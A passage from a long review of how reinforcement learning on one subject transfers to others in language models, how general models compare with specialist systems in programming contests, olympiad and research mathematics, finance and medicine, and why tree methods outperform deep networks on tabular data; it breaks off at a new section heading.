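Answer format can also affect scores. GPQA questions have four answer choices, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Qwen3-4B started at about 10%, which means many of its responses contained no answer the grader could use. After training on mathematics it reached 19.6%, still worse than guessing, so the nine-point gain in the table is not evidence of better scientific reasoning. Only the copies trained on science or puzzles ended above 25%.

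To limit the effect of format, Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained until accuracy levelled off, well after a model should have learned the expected format, and used the 32-billion-parameter model partly because it follows instructions better from the start. Their results are therefore harder to attribute to format. However, they reported the checkpoint with the best average over all 13 tasks, which makes transfer look better than it would at a fixed stopping point.

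### What mathematics training does to puzzles and code

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a more detailed test in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, using the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and the instruct version, which had already learned from demonstrations to follow instructions. They trained each version on mathematics from DeepScaleR (a set of competition problems), Countdown (a game of combining given numbers to reach a target), or both. In all six runs, the average puzzle score rose and the average coding score fell.

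The averages combine gains and losses on individual tests. After DeepScaleR training, the base model's score rose from 70% to 82% on HumanEval but fell from 65% to 39% on MBPP, another set of short programming exercises. The fall seems more likely to come from a change in how the model responds to a particular prompt than from a loss of programming knowledge. Both tests consist of beginner's programs, so it seems unlikely that practice in mathematics would improve the model's ability on one and badly damage it on the other. But the prompts differ, since MBPP's includes three worked examples and HumanEval's includes none. In Guru, the same base model gained on both tests from training outside programming.

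Most of the base model's gain on zebra puzzles probably came from learning to answer properly. Training on DeepScaleR raised its score from 0.3% to 21%, but training on code raised it to 31%, and the instruct version scored 31.5% before any reinforcement learning. After mathematics training, the instruct version got slightly worse on zebra puzzles, but its score on liar puzzles rose from 10% to 25%, which is better evidence that something useful carried over.

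Transfer could fail even within mathematics. DeepScaleR training raised the base model's MATH500 score by almost 20 points but left its Countdown score at practically zero, because the model did not follow the rule of using every number exactly once. Training on Countdown raised that score to 77%. The instruct version, which already scored 24% on Countdown, gained 11 points there from DeepScaleR training. This fits the condition that a model must have some success at a task before improvements on other tasks carry over to it, although here the base model lacked the ability to follow the rules, not arithmetic.

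Code training improved the instruct model on most other tasks but harmed the base model on most of them. Li, Pan and colleagues found that the base model had started using the code data's rigid format in its other answers, so the grader could not extract them. A developer who wants skills to transfer should therefore probably teach the model to follow instructions first.

### Rewards compared with demonstrations

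Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that the training method largely determines whether gains in mathematics spread to other tasks. They first compared more than 20 open models that others had tuned for reasoning. Models trained with rewards (RL) tended to improve outside mathematics, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage.

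Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one with rewards for correct answers and the other on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. Each figure is an average over four benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Base model | After RL | After demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
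| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

The published average for RL on other reasoning is 60.0%, but its four component scores average 51.0%. The two methods raised mathematics scores by similar amounts, so the difference in the last row is not simply the result of one method training the model harder.

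Huan and colleagues explain this by drift, or how far training moves a model from its original behavior. In RL, the model learns from its own answers, so training mostly changes how often it writes things it would already have written. Training on demonstrations raises the probability of words and habits that the model would rarely produce itself. When Huan and colleagues compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's, they found much larger changes after training on demonstrations. RL mainly changed the model's use of logical connectives such as "but" and "so", while training on demonstrations changed its use of many words irrelevant to the task.

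They also measured how far the vectors inside the network had moved, but this evidence is weaker. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was almost the same for the RL model (36.9) and the model trained on demonstrations (38.2), even though one model improved on these tasks and the other lost more than half its score. Drift in the output probabilities fits the results better, but it is still a correlation.

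The paper's transfer index is the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. It is very sensitive to tasks on which the base model scores low. The RL model's index for tasks that need little reasoning is 29%, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10% to 28%. A second model trained on demonstrations, with shorter solutions, has an index of 742% for other reasoning tasks, mainly because its gain in mathematics, the divisor, was so small.

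How researchers run a test can affect a model's score more than the training does. On ACPBench, a planning benchmark, Huan and colleagues measured 10.7% for Qwen3-14B-Base, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same model in an October 2026 study. Training on mathematics therefore appears to have added 55 points in the first study and 12 in the second. Scores for instruction-following and on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, rose in the first study and fell in the second, though both teams took their mathematics problems from the same source.

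HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model with no relevant knowledge should still get about half of them right by guessing. After training on demonstrations, both models in the 2026 study scored exactly 0%. They must have failed to answer in the required form, which matters to users but is different from losing knowledge.

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) qualify the claim that RL generalises better than training on demonstrations (SFT). They measured performance throughout training, including on a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10, and in the transfer test they count as 11, 12 and 13. During SFT, accuracy under the new rule peaked early and then declined, while accuracy under the old rule kept rising. RL then recovered part of the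 lost accuracy but generally did not exceed the early peak. Comparing only the end of each stage would therefore give the false impression that RL had created the ability to generalise.

Recovery also depended on how many of the training problems the model could already solve when RL began. It worked when that share was roughly 40% to 80%, since very few or very many successes gave a poor training signal. In a broader test with Qwen2.5-7B, the average on six benchmarks outside mathematics fell from a peak of 55.3% to 51.1% during training on demonstrations, and RL on mathematics brought it back to 54.6%. The recovery was uneven across benchmarks, with scores on two broad knowledge tests ending four points above their values at the peak and instruction-following remaining nine points below.

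### The same mathematics in two different models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, with RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. On 8 of 14 tasks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Task | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
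| AIME 2024 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| Tool use | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Instruction-following | −6.6 | −1.2 |

Results from one model family cannot be generalized to all of them, which is a problem for a literature that relies so heavily on Qwen. But the comparison between Qwen and Gemma does not isolate the effect of model family, because Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model. On planning, Qwen rose from 54% to 66% and Gemma fell from 69% to 65%, so they finished at almost the same level. Part of Qwen's apparent transfer may therefore be improvement that Gemma had already gained from its earlier post-training. Gemma also improved very little at mathematics, so it had less to transfer.

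Qwen's decline on tool use illustrates how a tendency to keep going, which may help with a long proof, can hurt when the task is to make one call and stop. On a prompt for five facts about axolotls, the base model correctly made a single call to the right tool. After mathematics training, the model made the same call but then added a request for the tool's output, made-up further exchanges and the same call again, so the grader marked it wrong.

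One result looks more like true skill transfer. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training, it did better at mathematics than after the same number of steps on mathematics alone. It scored 46% instead of 33% on AIME 2024, and 25% instead of 18% on OMEGA, another mathematics test. However, they ran each version only once. Some of the lead may also come from faster learning, because when they extended the runs to 350 steps, the mixed version levelled off while the version trained on mathematics alone kept improving.

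In the longer runs, curves fitted to the first 200 steps predicted later scores well in mathematics, the training subject, but less reliably in programming and planning. Developers can therefore predict the effect of more computation better in the training subject than in other subjects.

### Whether RL adds ability or brings out what is there

If RL only brings out abilities that a model already has, pretraining limits what can transfer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues, makes the best-known case that RL works this way. They found that RL models solve more problems than their base models when both get one attempt at each, but that the base models solve more when both get many attempts. They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't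 give it new ones.

A simple example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 50% of the time and the other 0.3% of the time. After RL, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. Pass@1 rises from about 25% to 45%, while Pass@1024 falls from about 98% to 50%. Pass@1024 depends mainly on problems that a model solves about once in a thousand tries, which hardly affect Pass@1.

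In experiments by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, base models again overtook RL models when both had enough attempts, but only in some conditions. On AIME 2024, the base model overtook the 7-billion-parameter Guru model at 64 attempts per problem, but never overtook the 32-billion-parameter one. On zebra puzzles, both RL models solved problems that their base models did not. Guru's training data include zebra puzzles, so this is evidence that direct practice can extend the range of problems a model solves, but not that practice in other subjects can. Making the RL model's sampling more random also recovered some of the solutions it seemed to have lost.

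The 2026 experiments are a better test of transfer because Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, then sampled 1,024 answers to every question in several subjects.

| Test | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
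| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

Training on another subject most clearly widened the range of problems solved in BoxNet, where the model directs agents that move coloured boxes to matching targets. The base model rarely succeeded at it, so there was plenty of room to improve. After the same training, Gemma's Pass@1 on BoxNet fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. The mathematics training therefore helped both models solve more BoxNet problems when given many attempts, though it made Gemma less reliable on a single attempt. Across the two models and the extra version of Qwen trained with programming data, Pass@1024 fell in 11 of 18 comparisons and rose in 7.

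Many of these changes are too small to interpret. Each AIME has 30 questions, and the fall in 2024 and the rise in 2025 each depend on two of them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues calculate that changes of this size would be unsurprising if training had no effect on coverage. With so many attempts, a model can also get answers right by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. On a four-option test such as GPQA, it would almost certainly succeed, so a perfect score isn't evidence of ability. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), whom Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite, found that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model appears to solve more problems.

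Some of the changes on individual problems are too large to be luck. One CodeContests problem is to sum the differences between all pairs in a long list. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. The version trained on mathematics and programming never did, because every program it wrote was too slow. On a problem about switching on lamps, the trained version succeeded 74 times and the base model never did. Although the model's average programming score rose, training removed a useful approach to the first problem while making one available for the second.

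Mathematics training also narrowed the range of methods Qwen used, which is consistent with the strategy-selection theorem. When the researchers compared equal numbers of answers from before and after training, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7 across 240 questions.

Longer RL training may expand the range of problems a model can solve. According to Cheng, Huang and colleagues, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported such an expansion, especially where the base model had started badly. None of these experiments can settle whether an ability is new, because a base model that fails 1,024 times might succeed on the next attempt. The distinction matters less in practice than the dispute suggests, because a user who gets one answer benefits greatly if the success rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, even though the base model could already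 solve the problem occasionally.

### Training on many subjects at once

Commercial laboratories train models on many subjects together, so the effects of mixing subjects are at least as relevant as the effects of training on one. Cheng, Hao and colleagues combined their six sets of 3,000 problems and trained one model on all of them. On each subject it did about as well as the copy trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better, so adding subjects did little harm and may have helped.

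The full Guru model, trained on all 92,000 problems, averaged 43.3% over 17 benchmarks at 7 billion parameters, compared with 35.4% for the best rival trained by RL from the same base model. Much of this lead came from subjects the rivals had not been trained on. On zebra puzzles, Guru scored 39%, while three models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. On the two benchmarks outside Guru's training subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly below one of its rivals. The 32-billion-parameter model led on both, but by only 0.2 points on one. Guru clearly improved in many subjects at once, but most of the improvement seems to come from adding a dataset for each subject.

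When models trained on subjects one after another, the order strongly affected their scores. Yang and colleagues' model reached 83% in mathematics and 41% in science if it trained on mathematics first, but 78% and 25% if it trained on science first. The average over mathematics, science and logic ranged from 56% to 70% depending on the order. Mixing all three gave 72%, slightly more than the 70% average of three models that each trained on one subject. Logic gained most from the mixture, rising from 88% to 95%, even though science training before or after logic had lowered the logic score by 5 to 8 points. Losses in sequential training may therefore result more from forgetting than from a conflict between the subjects.

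Another way to combine subjects is to train an expert model for each and transfer their skills to one student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher scores each token by how much more probability it gives that token than the student does. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, tested this with students of up to 14 billion parameters. When the teacher and student came from the same base model, training only on mathematics prompts brought the student close to the teacher's level in programming too. With a teacher from a different base model, the student improved mainly in the subject of the prompts.

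This spread differs from the one in the RL experiments because the teacher already had the programming skill, and the student seems to have picked up the teacher's general way of working. The effect could also be harmful. Training with a teacher that was worse at science than its student lowered the student's science score, even when the prompts were all mathematics. For the same reason, developers who assign each subject to its own expert cannot limit each expert's influence to that subject. Li, Kong and colleagues found that changing the share of prompts from each expert improved some skills and worsened others.

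These results can be applied to frontier models only with considerable caution. Transfer could be smaller in a frontier model, because it already follows instructions and answers in the right format, which is much of what the small base models gained from unrelated training. But transfer could be larger if bigger models make better use of what they learn, as the absence of a crossing in the 32-billion-parameter Guru model suggests. The small experiments mostly train on thousands of self-contained problems with short, checkable answers. An agent that spends hours using a computer must also plan, notice its own mistakes and recover from them, and these habits might carry over between jobs more easily than knowledge of algebra carries over to puzzles. Experiments on mathematics problems cannot test that. A laboratory with many training environments could test it by leaving out one family of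 them, such as all spreadsheet work, and measuring whether training on the rest still improves performance on that family.

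## General models against specialist systems in language, code and mathematics

Comparisons of general models with specialist systems involve much stronger models than the reinforcement learning experiments do, but they are far less controlled. The general model is usually newer and has been trained with more computation and on plenty of material from the specialist's field, so one cannot tell from the score alone why it won.

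Many specialist systems are general models that engineers have given extra training and hand-written procedures for one task. The best-documented comparison is between one such system and the general model that came after it.

### Programming contests

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared three of its own systems. Two were general reasoning models, o1 and its successor, o3. The third, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 adapted for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

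To make o1-ioi, OpenAI continued o1's RL on difficult programming problems and trained it to answer in the contest's format. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. An IOI problem consists of several subtasks with separate marks, and contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
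2. It generated 256 random test inputs, and the system grouped together all programs that gave the same outputs on every one. Correct programs should agree with each other, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.
3. The system scored each group, using a learned estimate of quality and deductions for failed tests. The engineers had tuned the weights on earlier contests.
4. It submitted programs from the best groups, rotating through the subtasks from the hardest down.

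OpenAI also tested all three systems on simulated contests from Codeforces, a competition website that rates its users much as chess players are rated.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
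| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating: 134 from extra training in programming, 285 from rejecting programs that failed the public tests, and 122 from the rest of the selection procedure. o3 used none of this hand-designed procedure, yet its rating was 510 points higher than that of the full o1-ioi system. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that lead would win about 95% of the time.

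o1-ioi competed live at the IOI and scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure could not identify them within the 50-submission limit.

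OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 396 with 50 submissions. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,024 programs, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. During RL, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. For a hard problem, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared its answers with the fast program's.

Several things besides generality favoured o3. OpenAI trained it with much more computation than o1, and the version that attempted the IOI problems had more recent training data, though OpenAI says the data ended before the contest and that a search found none of the problems in it. Though a general model, o3 had also had a great deal of practice in writing and running code. The comparison shows that a stronger model could do without o1-ioi's selection procedure, but OpenAI reported no run of o3 with that procedure,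 so we don't know whether it would have improved the result.

Later work suggests that such procedures remain useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) applied a similar one to gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight general model. Their system also generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from them in rotation. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI, which they say no open-weight model had done before. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026) went further, with a complete pipeline for competitive programming that includes selected problems, synthetic worked solutions, RL on programs that a computer can run and check, and repeated correction of answers. Its developers used the 2025 IOI to choose among their adaptations,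 so their test on the 2026 contest is the fairer measure.

The gains from general training extended beyond the contest. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real software, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points above o1 without a specialised selection procedure. Much of o1-ioi's selection procedure would be useless on this benchmark, because ordinary bug reports are not divided into subtasks with public tests.

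### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted the problems with two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. These systems worked in formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both used language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

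| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | OpenAI's experimental model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Medal standard | Silver | Gold | Gold |
| Time | Two to three days | Within the contest's limit | Within the contest's limit |
| Help from people | Experts translated problems and proofs | Hints on IMO problems in the instructions | No outside tools or internet |

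The gap in points is worth one problem, and the problems differed between the two years, so the gap is weak evidence that the language models were better at mathematics. The changes in time and in the need for translators are more impressive.

Google DeepMind replaced a specialist architecture with a general one, Gemini, but then specialised it for mathematics through its data and instructions. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that Google DeepMind gave this version additional RL using data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving, as well as access to a curated collection of good solutions. The olympiad's coordinators graded the answers and confirmed that they were correct, but did not examine the system that produced them.

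According to The Decoder, OpenAI says it did not train its model specifically on IMO tasks. Simon Willison's weblog quotes a statement contrasting the model with earlier systems for Go and poker, whose developers spent years on one narrow domain. Three former medallists graded the model's proofs.

However, Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) describes a three-person team that set out a few months before the olympiad to win gold. One member, Alexander Wei, belonged to an OpenAI group called MathGen. The article also says the team bet that it could use the competition's problems to train a model. This seems to conflict with the claim in The Decoder, unless the training used similar proofs and not the olympiad problems themselves. Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu said the important advances were general ones, in grading answers that have no single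 correct form and in working on a hard problem for hours. In a discussion in the Lean community's archive (2025), one participant read OpenAI's "general-purpose" as leaving room for tuning to the IMO.

The evidence is stronger for general methods than for general mathematical skill. The Decoder reports that OpenAI used the same RL system for ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer, and for an entry in a programming contest run by AtCoder. Two months after the olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the university programming finals. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes this result as building directly on the IMO work. AlphaGeometry could not have entered a programming contest. But each laboratory may also have added programming data, so these results are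 evidence of method reuse and possibly joint improvement, not of skill transfer.

The participant in the Lean discussion also suggested a test of whether the new techniques worked easily on research mathematics. If they did, OpenAI should begin proving conjectures within months.

### Open problems in mathematics

OpenAI announced a result of this kind ten months later, in May 2026. The unit distance problem is to determine how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. An OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs than the grid-based ones, by a factor that grows as a power of n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI said the model was a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not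 trained specifically for mathematics or given a program for searching through proof strategies.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported further progress on open problems, made with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results in six areas, including group theory, lattice cryptography and high-dimensional geometry. These results may be the clearest case of a general model doing research mathematics, because OpenAI sells the same model for programming and office work.

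The much larger release of October 2026 is harder to classify as the work of a general or a specialist model. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to "an internal frontier model", but doesn't call it general-purpose or explain how the company trained it. The announcement links to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which used an internal model to work on a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI had begun training that model in late August and found it significantly more capable at mathematics than its earlier systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem*. OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind the manuscripts and wants to evaluate its frontier models on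 other sciences. These plans make it likely that the model is general, but it could still have had unusually heavy training in mathematics.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, so it apparently did not build a special search procedure for most of them. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. There were exceptions, including results on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Navier–Stokes effort also differed, using about 10,000 agents in groups, some looking for a proof and others for a counterexample. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the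 single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. If each group of results answered one problem, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of them. This is not quite a success rate, because the company published only results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release the problems the model failed on as well.

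Verification is also incomplete. About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Engadget reported that OpenAI's mathematical advisory group had confirmed the results,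 but International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed them.

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but people still have to check that the code matches what the paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. On October 26 OpenAI announced three more results. It released the output for two but is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem, while a committee of five physicists considers it.

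Nobody ran a specialist system on the same 4,000 problems, so the October release does not show whether a general model is better than one designed for proofs. It does show formal methods being used in a new way. In 2024 people translated olympiad problems into Lean for AlphaProof. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). General models now do some of the work of specialist provers, but they still check answers in the formal language those provers use. Luong and Lockhart say that Google DeepMind is still developing AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and they expect future tools to combine natural language with formal checking.

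### Finance and medicine

Some of the earliest comparisons of this kind were in finance and medicine. Most of the models tested are now several generations old, but some of the studies were better designed.

In 2023 Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On ConvFinQA, which asks a series of linked questions about company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. GPT-4 was the stronger model in general, and it had probably been trained on many company reports too, since they are widely available online. The result therefore doesn't prove that a company should not train its own model, though many people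 took it that way.

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison using MedQA, a test in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. For each question, its method found similar practice questions, showed GPT-4 worked answers to them, asked the question several times with the answer choices in different orders, and took the most common answer. With these medical examples but no retraining, GPT-4 scored 90.2%, while Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had special medical training, had scored 86.5%.

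In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jeong, Garg and colleagues avoided the main difficulty with these contests by comparing medical models with the general models they were built from, so both models in each pair had the same size and original training. They also chose the best prompt for each model separately. With three examples in the prompt, the medical language models did significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, and the rest were ties. Much of the apparent benefit of medical training in earlier studies may therefore have come from prompts that suited the medical model better.

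Google's MedGemma, from 2025, is a more successful case. Its 27-billion-parameter text model scored 87.7% on MedQA, compared with about 75% for Gemma 3, the general model of the same size that Google built it from. That score was within about three points of DeepSeek-R1, a general model many times larger. MedGemma's training included practice questions from MedQA, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the exam rather than better medical judgement.

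### What a win by a general model shows

When a general model beats a specialist system, the specialist design was not necessary for that level of performance, at least for a developer with enough computation. But this doesn't establish that the general model's skill came from other subjects, because it may have had just as much training in the tested subject as the specialist, as did the model trained on all six Guru subjects at once.

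Outsiders usually cannot tell how much of this training the leading models had. The Navier–Stokes result is an example. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems and had put their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. In the statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on these sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denies that any person or agent on the project looked at user data, and says that its proof is independent and significantly different. It acknowledges that it can use de-identified user data to improve its models. Even if none of these drafts reached the model, it surely trained on a great deal of published mathematics.

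The published contest compares a specialised version of o1 with a newer model, o3, that was not specialised in the same way. It therefore doesn't show whether specialisation still helps, or whether o3's programming skill came from something other than RL on programming. To test the first, OpenAI would need to specialise o3 as it had specialised o1. To test the second, it would need to train a version of o3 with the same total computation but no RL on programming.

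The Codeforces results give a rough idea of how long the advantage of specialisation lasts. Specialising o1 into o1-ioi raised its rating by 541 points, while the move from o1 to o3 raised it by 1,051. The next general model gained about twice as much, and it also improved at software repair. A company that had spent a year on a procedure like o1-ioi's would have had only a short lead.

But developers can also specialise newer general models. Samadi and colleagues took one and added much the same kind of selection procedure, which raised its result to a gold medal. MedGemma likewise started from a recent general model. In these cases, progress in general models helps specialist systems too, because developers can build them on each improved model.

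The benefit of tuning depends on what the general model lacks. Most of the gain in o1-ioi came from choosing among programs the model could already write, and much of this reason to specialise disappeared once o3 learned to test its own work. The medical models that Jeong and colleagues examined mostly gained nothing from further medical training, perhaps because the general models they were built on had already been trained on much of the same literature. Tuning is more useful when the useful data are private, when the output must follow an unusual format, or when a small model must replace a large one that costs too much to run.

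## General methods on tables, time series and biological data

The Transformer could be trained on large amounts of text, code and photographs in a common format. Business records, measurements over time and readings from single cells are scarcer and more varied, and in all three areas simple methods have outperformed deep networks. These results may mean that the architecture does not suit the data, or only that nobody had yet found the right pretraining data or the right way to present the problem.

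### Why trees beat deep networks on tables

In a table, each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a property, such as age or income. The usual task is to predict one column from the others. For about 20 years, the leading tool was gradient-boosted decision trees, available in programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. A decision tree splits rows by yes/no tests on one column at a time, such as whether income exceeds $40,000, and gives the same prediction to every row with the same results. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

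Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree methods with four neural networks, two of them Transformers, on 45 datasets. They trained the models on at most 10,000 rows in the main comparison and tried about 400 combinations of settings for each model on each dataset. The tree methods did better however many combinations were tried, and needed much less computation.

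The researchers then altered the data to see what would narrow or widen the gap. They first smoothed the outcomes in the training data. Outcomes in a table often jump at a threshold. For example, a fare may drop when a passenger turns 65. A tree can reproduce this jump with one split at that age, while a network tends to smooth it out. After smoothing, the trees were much less accurate, but the networks' accuracy hardly changed.

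Many columns are also useless for the prediction. Boosted trees did almost as well after the researchers removed the less important half of the columns. Removing such columns narrowed the gap between the simpler networks and the trees, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

A small example shows how an irrelevant column can make predictions worse. A lender wants to predict whether customer D will repay a loan, using income and account number, each expressed as its distance from the average. Only income is relevant.

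| Customer | Income | Account number | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −3 | yes |
| B | −1 | +3 | no |
| C | −1 | −3 | no |
| D | +1 | +3 | ? |

A tree splits on the column that best separates "yes" from "no". Income, unlike the account number, separates them perfectly, so the tree correctly predicts "yes" for D. A method that copies the outcome of the closest known row predicts "no", because D is 2 units from B and 6 from A. Rescaling the account number would fix this table, but nine irrelevant columns on the same scale as income could together put two customers 6 units apart.

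The second method fails because it treats all directions in the data alike. Suppose we replace the two columns with their sum and their difference, which rotates the data and stretches it evenly. B is still the closest row to D, so the second method's prediction stays the same. But the tree now gets D wrong too. The difference column is 4 for A, −4 for B and 2 for C, so the tree splits at about 3 and predicts "no" for D, whose difference is −2.

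Grinsztajn and colleagues found the same in real data. When they randomly rotated their datasets, the trees did worse than the networks, while a plain residual network did as well as before. Such a network mixes all the columns in its first layer, so it starts with no information about which numbers belong to the same property. They cite a 2004 proof by Andrew Ng that, in the worst case, any method unaffected by rotation needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

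The two Transformers gave each column its own learned vector, which preserves the column's identity, and they were less affected by irrelevant columns. They still performed worse than the tree-based models, so rotation invariance cannot be the whole explanation.

### A Transformer that learns from artificial tables

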